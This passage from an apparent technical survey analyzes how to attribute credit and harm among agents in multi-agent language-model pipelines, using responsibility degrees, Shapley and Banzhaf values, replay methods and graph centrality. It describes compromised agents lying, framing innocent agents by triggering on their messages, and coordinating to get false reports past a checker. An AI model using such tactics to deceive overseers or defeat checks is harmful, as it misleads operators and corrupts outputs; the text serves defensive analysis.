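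Philosophers illustrate this problem with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suppose both rocks hit at the same moment and either alone would have shattered it. Removing one throw at a time then identifies no cause, because the other rock still shatters the bottle. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, 1/(*k* + 1), avoids this by counting *k*, the smallest number of other changes needed before a throw decides the outcome. Suzy's throw decides the outcome once Billy doesn't throw, so *k* = 1 and her degree is 1/2.

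The degree also applies to a successful run of the reporting pipeline. If the only alternative to an agent's work is its absence, the degrees of responsibility for the correct report are:

- **R1 and R2:** 1/2 each, because the report depends on either one once the other is gone.
- **W:** 1, because the report depends on W with no other changes.
- **C:** 0, because no combination of missing agents makes the correct report depend on C.

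These numbers add up to 2. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) use the degree to analyze accidents involving robots and AI agents, and they stress that it is not a share and need not add up to one. Two commands that could each have caused the accident alone get 1/2 each, while a method that allows only one culprit would require an arbitrary choice between them. Chockler notes that the degree also matches, at least qualitatively, how people assign responsibility.

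The degree is useful for analyzing outages. Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to measure fault tolerance, since a system in which every component has a low degree can survive several failures at once. R1's degree of 1/2 correctly implies that the pipeline survives losing one retriever.

The degree of responsibility does not measure danger: C has a degree of 0 but can do damage of 1.0. Chockler and Halpern say that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. Their definition also allows alternatives other than removing the agent. If the model of the pipeline includes lying, C's degree for the correct report rises to 1, because a lie from C would have prevented that report.

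One could also compute each agent's degree of responsibility for keeping false reports out. A lie from W gets past C 20% of the time, and in those cases W's degree is 1. In the other 80%, C would also have to be missing for the lie to get through, so W's degree is 1/2. The average is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. By the same reasoning, each retriever gets 0.75 and C gets 1. The agents rank in the same order as they do by damage, but W's 0.6 is three times its actual damage of 0.2, because the degree depends on how many other changes are needed and not on how likely they are. The calculation also requires knowing the effect of every lie, which is enough to compute the damage directly.

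Another weakness is that the degree depends only on the smallest set of changes. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives a three-player example where players 1 and 3 can jointly determine the outcome, and so can players 2 and 3. All three have degree 1/2, although player 3 belongs to both pairs.

An attacker can use removal tests to frame an innocent agent. Du and Chen describe a compromised agent that issues a harmful command only when it receives a particular message from another agent, and cites that message as its reason. Removing the message prevents the harm, so an honest rerun gives the innocent sender a degree of 1. A compromised C could do this to R1 by lying only on days when R1 has sent a figure. Du and Chen therefore separate causal involvement from culpability, and find an agent culpable only if it also broke a rule that applied to it.

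### Silence as an unusual message

Removing an agent by replacing its message with an empty one has another problem. Agents hardly ever send empty messages, so the agents downstream read something they almost never see in normal work, and their reaction may reveal little about how they use ordinary messages. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) analyze this problem mathematically in *The Trace Is the State*. They train teams of agents and want to know how good each message was compared with others the same agent could have sent.

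Suppose that agent *i* would send an empty message with probability π(∅), and that a later agent's prompt includes *i*'s message word for word. Let *P* be the distribution of what the later agent reads when *i* is present, and *P*∅ the distribution when *i* is silenced. The total variation distance (TV) between them is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Chen and colleagues prove that

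$$\text{TV}(P, P_\emptyset) \ge 1 - \pi(\emptyset)$$

To see why, take the event that the later agent reads a non-empty message from *i*. Its probability is 1 − π(∅) when *i* is present and zero when *i* is silenced. The distance is the largest difference in probability over all events, so it is at least 1 − π(∅).

The second part of the proposition limits how much the shift can matter. Let *V*(*o*) be the expected final score when the later agent reads *o*, and let *B* be the average of *V* with *i* present minus its average with *i* silenced. Then

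$$|B| \le (\max V - \min V) \times \text{TV}(P, P_\emptyset)$$

Silencing agent *i* moves some probability from one set of prompts to another, and each unit of probability moved can change the score by at most the full range of *V*. More reruns would make the estimate of *B* more precise but would not reduce *B* itself.

A large shift in an agent's messages may still have no effect on the outcome. R1 never sends an empty message, so silencing it gives the maximum distance of 1. But *B* is 0, because W writes the same report from R2's figure. Silencing W also gives a distance of 1, but in that case *B* is 1.

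Chen and colleagues call *B* a bias. Write *Q*(*a*) for the expected score after message *a*, and *Q̄* for the average over the messages that the agent would normally send. Comparing *a* with silence then gives

$$Q(a) - Q(\emptyset) = \underbrace{[Q(a) - \bar{Q}]}_{\text{value of this message}} + \underbrace{[\bar{Q} - Q(\emptyset)]}_{B}$$

*B* is the same for every message the agent might send at that point, so it doesn't affect which of them looks best, but it distorts comparisons between messages from different agents. *B* is also the agent's leave-one-out score at that point, if removing the agent means keeping it silent. Someone who wants to know what the agent's presence is worth would therefore not consider it a bias.

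### Replaying with other messages

Chen and colleagues propose a remedy called C3, which uses the same kind of replay as Shah's tool but compares a message with realistic alternatives. It draws several messages that the agent could have sent at that point and reruns the rest of the pipeline several times with each. A message's value is its average score minus the average score of the others.

Like other replays, C3 needs a complete record, including the side effects of tools, the contents of memory, and decisions about which agent acts next. With such a record, it is exact apart from random error. A random component may be resampled instead of recorded, but this adds noise.

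Chen and colleagues tested C3 on mathematics problems with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In a team of two, a Reasoner wrote a plan and an Actor solved the problem. C3 ranked the Reasoner's possible messages using four reruns per message. Its ranking correlated at 0.69 with a reference ranking based on 16 fresh reruns. Two such reference rankings correlated at 0.73 with each other, so there was little room for improvement. A model trained on the same data to predict each message's value reached only 0.29, and four times as much data did not close the gap.

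The random error in C3's estimates does not depend on the number of agents. With *n* alternative messages, *M* reruns in total at one point, and variance σ² in the score after a given message, the variance of each estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 n^2}{M(n-1)}$$

The observed variance was between 0.90 and 1.07 times this prediction in teams with 2 to 10 turns, but the rankings became much less reliable in long chains. When Chen and colleagues split the reruns in half and ranked the first agent's messages using each half, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.64 in the two-agent team and only 0.01 in a ten-agent chain. The first agent in that chain restated the problem, and one ordinary restatement was about as good as another. A restatement with one number changed would presumably have ruined the answer, but C3 would be very unlikely to test one.

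They also measured *B* directly by silencing the Reasoner in a three-agent team on 150 questions. On 52 of them, the Reasoner's message had an above-median influence on the answer and some of its possible messages worked better than others. *B* averaged only +0.02 there, but the middle half of the values ranged from −0.08 to +0.19, so silencing the Reasoner hurt on some questions and helped on others. Part of this spread is probably noise, since an average over 16 pass-or-fail runs can easily be off by 0.1. *B* was exactly zero on 22 of 23 other questions where the influence was also high but the possible messages scored equally well. Replacing the empty message with a fixed placeholder made no detectable difference (*p* = 0.92).

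C3 also worked well for training. A two-agent team trained with it solved 82.8% of the problems in MATH500, a standard set of competition problems, against 74.5% for the stronger of two other methods. When the agents could write longer answers, the gap shrank to 89.5% against 89.0%, although C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than one of the other methods. Neither of those methods uses ablation, so these results support C3 as a training method but don't show that it beats ablation.

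A defender can reply to the argument about distribution shift that a compromised agent also sends messages it would hardly ever send otherwise, so testing the downstream agents only on normal messages would leave out the inputs that matter most. In the reporting pipeline, C3 gives all four agents a value of zero, as redrawing their honest outputs did.

Even with this reply, silence is still a poor stand-in for an attack. An empty message is easy to notice, so W turns to the other retriever, but W follows a false figure half the time because it looks like any other figure. Silence is at most one of an attacker's options, so a later section treats ablation as a lower bound on damage.

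The same replay is just as exact with a hostile message, as in the previous section's substitution tests. When the score is false reports, the replay shows C's damage of 1.0, which silencing or deleting C would not show.

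## How is influence divided when agents act in combination?

Removing agents one at a time gave both retrievers in the reporting pipeline a score of zero, although the pipeline produces no report when both are missing. A measure that gives them credit has to consider groups of agents. The best-known such measure is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) describes it as a way to evaluate a player's prospects in a game before play begins. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as the player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random.

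The calculation starts from a cooperative game, which is a set of players, here the agents, and a rule that gives every coalition *S* a value *v*(*S*). In the contribution game, *v*(*S*) is 1 if the members of *S* can produce a correct report without the other agents, and 0 if they can't. Under the removal rules from the previous section, a coalition needs W and at least one retriever to produce a correct report.

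### Adding agents one at a time

Suppose an operator builds the team from nothing, adding agents in a random order, and credits each agent with the rise in *v* when it joins. C never changes *v*, so only the order of the other three matters:

| Order of joining | Agent that completes a working team |
|---|---|
| R1, R2, W | W |
| R2, R1, W | W |
| R1, W, R2 | W |
| R2, W, R1 | W |
| W, R1, R2 | R1 |
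| W, R2, R1 | R2 |

W completes the team in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3. R1 and R2 each complete it in one order and get 1/6. C gets 0. For any game with a set *N* of *n* agents, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* join before agent *i*. The bracket is what *i* adds when it joins them.

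Kalai and Lifshitz (2025), in *On Shapley Values and Threshold Intervals*, list four axioms that the Shapley value satisfies. Shapley proved that no other way of dividing the credit satisfies all four:

- Efficiency: the agents' values add up to the value of the whole team.
- Symmetry: two agents that add the same amount to every coalition have the same value.
- Null player: an agent that adds nothing to any coalition has a value of zero.
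- Additivity: an agent's value for the sum of two scores is the sum of its values for each score.

Additivity is convenient for an operator who assigns a withheld report some fraction of the harm of a false one. The operator can compute the values for each outcome separately and change the fraction later without rerunning anything.

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes using Shapley values to train teams of language models, partly because an agent that duplicates another's work should earn almost no credit. This is only partly true in the reporting pipeline. If R1 were the only retriever, R1 and W would get 1/2 each. Adding R2 raises W's credit to 2/3 and lowers the retrievers' combined credit to 1/3, but R2 still gets 1/6 for work that R1 already does. The paper has no experiments, though it describes a practical way to run a coalition.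 The tester replays the recorded run up to the first turn of a missing agent. From there, the agents in the coalition write new messages, and each missing agent produces a fixed baseline output, such as an empty message.

### The chance of being decisive

The Banzhaf index gives every coalition of the other agents the same weight, whatever its size. W can join eight coalitions of R1, R2 and C, counting the empty one. Six of them contain a retriever, and W completes a working team in each of those, so its Banzhaf value is 3/4. R1 completes a team only if W is present and R2 is absent, which is true of two of the eight coalitions, so its value is 1/4. R2 also gets 1/4, and C gets 0. The values add up to 5/4, so the index does not satisfy efficiency.

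The Banzhaf index is a standard measure of voting power. A worked example in *Calculating Power Banzhaf Power Index* has five voters with 7, 6, 3, 3 and 2 votes, and a motion needs 16 votes to pass. The voters with 7 and 6 votes are each critical to six winning coalitions, so they have equal power. The voter with 2 votes is never critical and so has no power.

In computer science, the influence of an input to a Boolean function (one that turns a list of yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no output) is the chance that flipping that input would flip the output when all the inputs are fair coin tosses. For voting rules, this is the Banzhaf value. Ben-Or and Linial (1985), in *Collective Coin Flipping, Robust Voting Schemes and Minima of Banzhaf Values*, used it to study how a group can produce a fair random bit when some members cheat. They looked for voting schemes with small Banzhaf values, since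 a cheater gains most from a vote that often decides the outcome.

The idea extends to groups of cheaters. In *Coin-flipping games immune against linear-sized coalitions*, Alon and Naor define a coalition's influence towards an outcome as how much its members can raise the probability of that outcome above its level when everyone plays fairly, if all non-members still play fairly. In a majority vote among three people, one cheater raises the chance of a yes from 1/2 to 3/4, and two cheaters raise it to 1, so their influence towards yes is 1/4 and 1/2 respectively. Damage in the reporting pipeline has the same form, with a false report in place of a yes.

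Alon and Naor prove that in some games, a coalition with a share *c* of the players has an influence of at most a constant times *c*. Players in these games act in turn, and earlier choices determine who acts next. A single vote cannot offer the same protection. *Influential Coalitions for Boolean Functions I* (Bourgain, Kahn and Kalai, 2024) explains that for any fixed share of the voters, even 1%, a large enough electorate contains a group of that size that can almost always force a yes. These theorems assume that honest votes are coin tosses. Honest agents mostly agree on the right answer, so a team of agents may be harder to sway. Still, adding more agents to a vote does not by itself rule out a powerful small group.

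Kalai and Lifshitz also describe a result by the mathematician Guillermo Owen that connects the two indices. Suppose each of the other agents is present with probability *p*, independently, and let $I_i^p$ be the chance that agent *i* is then decisive. The Banzhaf value is this chance at *p* = 1/2, and the Shapley value is its average over all *p*:

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 I_i^p \, dp$$

W is decisive if at least one retriever is present, which has probability 1 − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p* − *p*². This probability is 3/4 at *p* = 1/2 and averages 2/3 over *p* from 0 to 1. At *p* = 1 every other agent is present, and the probability is 1, which is W's leave-one-out score. R1 is decisive with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is 1/4 at *p* = 1/2, averages 1/6 over the same range, and falls to 0 at *p* = 1.

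The choice of *p* can greatly change a voter's measured influence. In an example from Kalai and Lifshitz, the majority decides an election among *n* voters unless the margin is below *n*^(2/3), in which case one voter, the judge, decides alone. With a million voters, that threshold is 10,000 votes. If everyone tosses a coin, the margin is usually around 1,000, so the judge almost always decides and has a Banzhaf value close to 1. If 55% of the voters favor one side, the margin is about 100,000 and the judge's vote hardly matters. The judge is decisive only when *p* is within about half a percentage point of 1/2, which gives a Shapley value of roughly 0.01.

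### The same formula in a different game

In the contribution game, each agent is either present or absent, but the relevant game for a defender is one where each agent is either honest or compromised. Let *u*(*S*) be the chance that a false report goes out when an attacker controls and coordinates the agents in *S* and the rest stay honest.

The value for each single agent is its damage from the first section. An attacker who controls a group can use one agent to defeat the safeguard against another. If both retrievers send the same false figure, W has no honest figure to choose. If the attacker controls W and one retriever, the retriever supplies a false source, W always uses it, and C passes the report because the text matches a source.

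| Agents under the attacker's control | Chance of a false report |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| W alone | 0.2 |
| One retriever alone | 0.5 |
| Both retrievers | 1 |
| W and at least one retriever | 1 |
| C, alone or with any others | 1 |

The attacker now takes over the agents one at a time in a random order. C comes first in 1/4 of the orders and adds 1. It comes second after a retriever in 1/6 of them and adds 0.5, and second after W in 1/12 and adds 0.8. By the time two others have fallen, a false report is certain and C adds nothing. Its Shapley value is therefore

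$$\phi_C = \tfrac{1}{4}(1) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.5) + \tfrac{1}{12}(0.8) = 0.40$$

The same calculation gives each retriever 0.233 and W 0.133.

| | R1 | R2 | W | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution game, Shapley | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0 |
| Contribution game, Banzhaf | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Compromise game, Shapley | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.133 | 0.40 |
| Compromise game, Banzhaf | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
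| Damage when compromised alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The agents' ranking reverses between the two games, with W falling from first to last and C rising from last to first, but switching between Shapley and Banzhaf values changes neither game's ranking. An operator who sees a Shapley value of zero for a team's checker needs to know which game it was computed for before deciding that the checker needs no protection.

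Lu and colleagues found that the choice of game also matters when the goal is to improve a team. They used Shapley values to choose one agent, then improved its prompt. The teams' average success rate afterward was 44.2% when the values came from removing agents and 49.1% when they came from giving agents improved prompts.

### When two agents do more harm together

W alone causes a false report 20% of the time and R1 alone 50%, but together they always succeed. Their pairwise synergy is the harm beyond the sum of the two separate damages:

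$$u(\{W, R1\}) - u(\{W\}) - u(\{R1\}) = 1 - 0.2 - 0.5 = 0.3$$

The synergy arises because R1 and W each remove an obstacle for the other. R1 normally depends on W choosing its figure, and W normally has to get past C. Anything that would let an attacker take over both at once, such as a shared password, is therefore more dangerous than you would expect from the damage each could do alone.

The synergy of the two retrievers is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and that of C and W is 1 − 1 − 0.2 = −0.2. The second value is negative because C alone already makes a false report certain, so adding W can't raise the probability further. It doesn't mean that C and W interfere with each other.

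Averaging can hide the synergy between two agents. Marichal and Mathonet (2014) study a weighted form of the Banzhaf interaction index, which averages a pair's synergy over all the coalitions the other agents could form. For W and R1, the synergy is 0.3 if R2 and C are honest, −0.5 if only R2 is also compromised, and 0 whenever C is compromised. The unweighted average is −0.05, which would make the pair seem slightly less dangerous than the sum of its parts. For an attacker who can take over only two agents, the right figure is 0.3, because R2 and C stay honest.

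### Groups and communication links

The Shapley value treats every order in which agents can join as equally likely, including orders in which related agents join far apart. The Owen value is for agents that belong to groups. The groups join in a random order, and the members of each group join one after another, also in a random order.

Suppose R1 and R2 are grouped because they share a model and a source, so a trick that works on one would probably work on the other. In the contribution game, W now gets 1/2 and each retriever gets 1/4. In the compromise game, C gets 0.467, each retriever still gets 0.233, and W drops to 0.067. The retrievers together get as much as C because taking over both makes a false report as certain as taking over C.

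Roger Myerson's version of the Shapley value takes communication links into account. Lu and colleagues apply it by ignoring the direction of the links, splitting each coalition into connected parts, and adding up the values of the parts. In a complete network every coalition is connected, so the Myerson value equals the Shapley value. The two values are also equal in the reporting pipeline's contribution game, because W is linked to each of the other three agents, so W and a retriever are always connected.

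The Myerson value gives invalid results in the compromise game. R1 and C have no direct link, so their separate values are added, and their coalition is worth 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, which can't be a probability. Both retrievers and C together are worth 2, and adding W connects them and brings the total back to 1. The Myerson values are 0.567 for C, 0.317 for each retriever and −0.20 for W, which would mean that compromising the writer makes the pipeline safer. Adding the values of disconnected parts suits profits that separate groups earn, but here every part contributes to the chance of the same event. An attacker can also coordinate agents that have no link inside the pipeline.

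### Reducing the number of runs

The number of coalitions doubles with each extra agent. Ten agents form 1,024 coalitions and twenty form more than a million, and each coalition needs several runs. Lu and colleagues limited their teams to at most six agents so that they could test every coalition. Even at that size, the methods based on many coalitions used 2.2 to 11.9 times as many tokens as leave-one-out, which often produced similar rankings.

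For larger teams, the usual solution is to draw *M* random orders and average what each agent adds when it joins. The error shrinks with the square root of *M*, so halving it takes four times as many orders. In the compromise game, what C adds has a standard deviation of about 0.43 across orders. The 95% margin of error for C's estimated value would be about ±0.08 with 100 random orders and about ±0.04 with 400. These margins assume that the operator knows *u*(*S*) exactly. If the operator estimates each coalition's value from 20 runs, those runs add further error.

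HiveMind, the stock-trading system from the previous section, avoids sampling by using the structure of the pipeline. Its method, DAG-Shapley, is named after directed acyclic graphs, which are one-way links without loops. Besides skipping the coalitions that can't produce a decision, it stores each agent's output and reuses it whenever the same agents have acted before:

- The three analysts run once each, for 3 model calls.
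- Each of the three outlook agents runs once for each of the 7 possible groups of analysts, for 21 calls.
- The trader runs once for each of the 49 remaining coalitions, for 49 calls.

The total is 73 calls, 84% fewer than the 448 needed if every coalition ran from the beginning. Xia and colleagues report that the Shapley values matched those from the full calculation in every case they tested.

Reusing an agent's outputs requires it to always give the same answer to the same input. Xia and colleagues set the temperature to 0, but a hosted model's answers can still vary at that setting. One unrepresentative answer from an analyst would affect every coalition that reuses it.

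When the team loses money, scoring the skipped coalitions as zero distorts the Shapley value, as it does leave-one-out. Suppose every coalition that can trade has the same negative Sharpe ratio. The trader joins after at least one analyst and at least one outlook agent in 9/14 of the possible joining orders, so it receives about 64% of the negative score, and each of the other six agents receives about 6%. HiveMind rewrites the prompt of the agent with the lowest Shapley value, which here would be the trader.

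A defender can't skip coalitions in this way, because a compromised agent is still present and every coalition can run. But the defender can skip any coalition that contains a smaller one already known to guarantee a false report. An attacker who controls more agents can do at least as much harm, since the extra agents can behave honestly. This shortcut reduces the number of coalitions to evaluate in the reporting pipeline from 16 to 8. It would save little in a pipeline where no small group can guarantee a false report.

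### Tracing extreme events to agents and moments

The players in a cooperative game can be individual actions instead of agents. In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) treat each action as a player and divide the blame for an extreme event among the actions. They simulated an economy, a stock market and a social network with language models as the participants, and collected runs in which inflation became unstable, the market became highly volatile, or opinions split.

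The value of a set of actions is the risk that results when those actions stay as they were and safe ones replace the rest. The safe action is to hold one's shares in the stock market, and to work and spend 80% in the economy. Subtracting the risk of a run with only safe actions makes the value of the empty set zero. An agent's share of the risk is the sum of its actions' scores, and a time step's share is the sum of all scores at that step.

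A run with 10 agents and 34 steps has 340 actions, too many for an exact calculation, so Tang and colleagues averaged over 1,000 random orders. To check the error, they calculated exact scores for runs with 4 agents and 5 steps. With 10 random orders, the cosine similarity between the estimated and exact scores averaged between 0.66 and 0.98, depending on the model and the simulation. With 1,000 orders, it was at least 0.99. Because these runs had only 20 actions each, the error in the longer runs may be larger.

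In the simulated economy, most of the risk built up long before the event, while in the other two simulations it usually appeared just before. Tang and colleagues also conclude that a small subset of agents typically drives an extreme event. That seems a little strong, because their measure of concentration, the Gini coefficient, averaged between 0.33 and 0.61, and it would be 0.5 if five of ten agents shared all the risk equally.

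The researchers tested the scores by replacing the highest-scoring actions with safe ones and measuring how far the risk fell. In the economy with GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, replacing the top ten actions cut the risk by 45%, compared with 27% for the best rival method and 8% for random scores. The Shapley scores did best in 24 of 30 comparisons. But in one of those 24, replacing the top three actions raised the risk by 32%, and the Shapley scores came first only because replacing the actions chosen by the other methods raised it more. A Shapley score is an average over all combinations, so high scores don't guarantee that replacing a particular three actions will reduce the risk.

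Another limitation is that every action in these reruns is either replayed or replaced, so no agent makes a new decision. If one trader's panic caused another's, replacing the first trader's sale would still leave the second's in place. An agent's score can also depend on how finely the analyst divides its work. In the contribution game, the two retrievers get a combined 1/3 when treated as separate players but 1/2 when treated as one. Splitting one agent's work into many actions can shift its total in the same way.

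### From fair shares to forecasts of harm

Shapley's axioms describe a fair way to divide something, but the efficiency axiom, which requires the shares to add up to the total, fits harm badly. Harm has no fixed total to divide, because two agents can each be able to cause all of it. In the compromise game, a compromised C causes a false report every time, but its Shapley value is only 0.40 because the shares have to add up to 1, while the four agents' separate damages add up to 2.2. Symmetry and the null player axiom are more reasonable for a defender, and the Banzhaf index satisfies both without requiring a fixed total.

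A more serious problem is that both indices average over coalitions that may never occur. Suppose one agent in a payment system requests payments and another approves them. An attacker who controls both can steal all the money, but controlling only one achieves nothing. A third agent fills in the bank details, and an attacker who controls only that agent can misdirect 40% of the money. The Shapley values are 0.367 each for the requester and the approver and 0.267 for the agent with the bank details. An operator who expects attackers to take over one agent at a time should protect the agent with the bank details first, but that agent has the lowest Shapley value.

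Owen's result suggests a remedy, which is to choose a realistic *p* instead of averaging over all of them. If each of the other agents is compromised with probability *p*, independently, the expected harm that agent *i* adds is

$$\sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} p^{|S|}(1-p)^{n-1-|S|}\,\bigl[u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S)\bigr]$$

At *p* = 0 this value is the damage the agent does when compromised alone. At *p* = 0.05 it is 0.94 for C, 0.49 for each retriever and 0.22 for W, all close to the damage each does alone. In the payment system it is 0.40 for the agent with the bank details and 0.05 for each of the other two. Real compromises are often not independent, since agents may share a model or read the same poisoned web page. Agents that are likely to be compromised together can count as one player.

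The Shapley value would suit an attack that spreads through the whole pipeline in a random order, because it measures the average harm added when each agent is compromised. Real attacks are more likely to follow the links between agents. A later section examines how well Shapley values have performed in tests against attacks.

When a full calculation requires too many experiments, testing single agents and pairs covers the attacks that need only one or two agents. For twenty agents, that means 20 + 190 = 210 experiments instead of more than a million. These tests would miss harm that takes three agents working together, but they would find the synergy between W and R1 and show that the requester and the approver in the payment system should not share a password.

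## What can the communication graph tell?

Even testing only single agents and pairs takes many runs. It takes much less computation to analyze only the communication graph, where each agent is a node and an arrow runs from each sender to each of its receivers. An operator can usually draw this graph from the system's configuration before the first run. A centrality measure then scores each node's importance.

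In the reporting pipeline, arrows run from R1 and R2 to W and from W to C. The published report needs its own node, with an arrow from C. Without that node, C appears to affect nobody.

### Counting links and paths

The simplest measure is degree, the number of links a node has. W has three, C has two and each retriever has one.

Betweenness counts how often a node lies on the shortest route between two others. If there are several equally short routes, the node gets credit for its share of them:

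$$\text{betweenness}(v) = \sum_{s \neq v \neq t} \frac{\text{shortest routes from } s \text{ to } t \text{ that pass through } v}{\text{all shortest routes from } s \text{ to } t}$$

W lies on the routes from each retriever to C and to the published report, so its betweenness is 4. C lies on the three routes to the report from R1, R2 and W, so its betweenness is 3. The retrievers have a betweenness of 0, because nothing passes through them. If the report were not a node, W's betweenness would be 2 and C's would be 0.

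One can also count how many nodes an agent's output can reach. The retrievers rank highest with three (W, C and the report), followed by W with two and C with one.

Katz centrality is a refinement that gives less weight to distant nodes. It counts walks, which are sequences of links followed in the direction of the arrows, and a walk of *k* links counts as ζ^*k*, where the decay factor ζ is usually between 0 and 1:

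$$K_i = \sum_{k \ge 1} \zeta^k \times (\text{number of walks of } k \text{ links that start at } i)$$

With ζ = 0.5, C scores 0.5, W scores 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, and each retriever scores 0.875. Some versions count the walks that arrive at a node instead. The retrievers then score 0, W scores 2ζ, and C scores ζ + 2ζ². C scores higher than W only if ζ is above 0.5.

A cut vertex is a node whose removal splits the graph into disconnected parts. Removing W separates the retrievers from C, and removing C separates every other agent from the report, so both are cut vertices.

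| Measure | R1 | R2 | W | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Betweenness | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Nodes downstream | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Katz, outgoing, ζ = 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Cut vertex | no | no | yes | yes |
| Damage: false report published | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

None of these measures ranks C first, the retrievers second and W last. As the first section showed, rewriting W's instructions can reduce R1's damage to zero. The rewrite doesn't change the graph, so any score computed from it stays the same and can't be right both before and after.

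The cut vertices match one earlier result, since they are exactly the agents whose silence stops the correct report, W and C. The graph is therefore a good guide to outages here, but only because W can work from one figure. If W needed both figures, silencing R1 would also stop the report, although R1 is not a cut vertex.

A later section compares centrality scores with CAIR's rankings, and another looks at how well degree predicts damage in large agent teams.

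### Eigenvector centrality in a one-way pipeline

Degree treats all links alike, but a link to an important agent may matter more than a link to a minor one. Eigenvector centrality makes each node's score proportional to the sum of its neighbors' scores. Let *A* be the adjacency matrix, with *a*ᵢⱼ = 1 if agent *i* reads agent *j*'s output and 0 otherwise. The scores **x** then satisfy

$$A\mathbf{x} = \lambda \mathbf{x}$$

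where λ is the largest eigenvalue of *A*. In a star of five agents where messages go both ways, λ is 2 and the hub's score is twice that of each leaf.

This measure fails in a pipeline without loops because every eigenvalue of *A* is zero. The entries of *A*^*k* count the walks of *k* links from one node to another. The longest walk in the reporting pipeline, from a retriever through W and C to the report, has three links, so *A*⁴ contains only zeros. Multiplying an eigenvector by *A*⁴ scales it by λ⁴ but must also give zero, so λ = 0. The same argument applies to any pipeline with *n* nodes and no loops, since no walk has more than *n* − 1 links.

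With λ = 0, the only solution without negative scores gives the whole score to the published report and nothing to any agent. Katz centrality avoids this problem because every walk through a one-way pipeline ends, so the sum has only a few terms. Counting paths is therefore the better way to get a centrality score for a one-way pipeline.

### A model of spreading errors

The choice of centrality measure is less arbitrary if it follows from a model of how errors spread. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, adapted such a model from research on epidemics. They track a single false claim and write *s*ᵢ(*t*) for the probability that agent *i* has adopted it by round *t*. An agent adopts the claim if it repeats it or relies on it, but not if it mentions the claim only to reject it. The update rule is

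$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_{j}\bigl(1-\beta\, a_{ij}\, s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here β is the chance that an agent picks up the claim from one sender in one round, and δ is the rate at which agents drop it. The first term covers agents that keep the claim, and the second covers agents that did not have it before. The product inside the brackets is the chance that every sender fails to pass it on.

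For example, if both retrievers have adopted a false figure and β is 0.5, W adopts it under the model with probability 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. In the reporting pipeline the actual probability is 1, because W has no correct figure to choose. The model treats each sender's influence on W as independent, so it omits the added effect of two sources agreeing.

While the claim is still rare, the products of small probabilities hardly matter, and the rule becomes linear:

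$$\mathbf{s}(t+1) \approx \bigl((1-\delta)I + \beta A\bigr)\,\mathbf{s}(t)$$

Each round multiplies the error by roughly (1 − δ) + βρ(*A*), where ρ(*A*), the spectral radius, is the size of the largest eigenvalue. The error therefore grows if

$$\beta\rho(A) > \delta$$

To fit β and δ, Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a random codeword and recorded which agents repeated it over five rounds, with 20 runs for each topology. The values of ρ(*A*) below follow from the graphs they used.

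| Topology | ρ(*A*) | Fitted β | Fitted δ | Is βρ(*A*) > δ? | Final share of agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way star | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | Yes | 1.00 |
| Complete network | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | Yes | 0.98 |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | No | 0.92 |

The codeword reached 92% of the agents in the chain, even though the chain should have been safe by the threshold. The threshold measures whether an error keeps growing as it circulates, and nothing circulates in a chain, so a one-way pipeline can never exceed it. An error can still do harm by getting through the chain's four links, which it usually does with β at 0.92. Being below the threshold therefore doesn't show that a one-way pipeline is safe.

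The fitted β also varies from 0.37 to 0.92 between topologies, although it is meant to describe the agents rather than the graph. An operator would have to run the system to measure β. Xie and colleagues call the threshold a heuristic rather than a calibrated predictor of risk.

### Where an error does the most harm

The linear model also identifies the most dangerous place for an error to start, provided the graph has loops. After many rounds, an error that began at agent *v* has approximately the form

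$$\mathbf{s}(t) \approx \bigl(1-\delta+\beta\rho(A)\bigr)^t \; \frac{y_v}{\mathbf{y}^{\top}\mathbf{x}}\;\mathbf{x}$$

The vectors **x** and **y** are the leading right and left eigenvectors, which satisfy *A***x** = ρ**x** and **y**ᵀ*A* = ρ**y**ᵀ. The entries of **x** determine which agents end up with most of the error, wherever it started. The starting agent *v* matters only through *y*ᵥ, so the most dangerous starting agent is the one with the largest entry in **y**.

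Xie and colleagues refer simply to the principal eigenvector. That causes no trouble in their star, because every link runs both ways, *A* is symmetric, and the two eigenvectors are the same. With one-way links they can be very different. Suppose C in the reporting pipeline can send comments back to W. Among the four agents, ρ(*A*) is now 1 and the two eigenvectors are:

| | R1 | R2 | W | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
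| Right eigenvector (where errors end up) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Left eigenvector (where errors do most harm by starting) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An error from either retriever enters the loop between W and C and stays there, but the right eigenvector gives both retrievers a score of zero because no agent sends them anything. An operator who used it would wrongly conclude that they are harmless. Software packages differ in the link direction they assume, so it is worth testing a package on a small example like this one before trusting its ranking.

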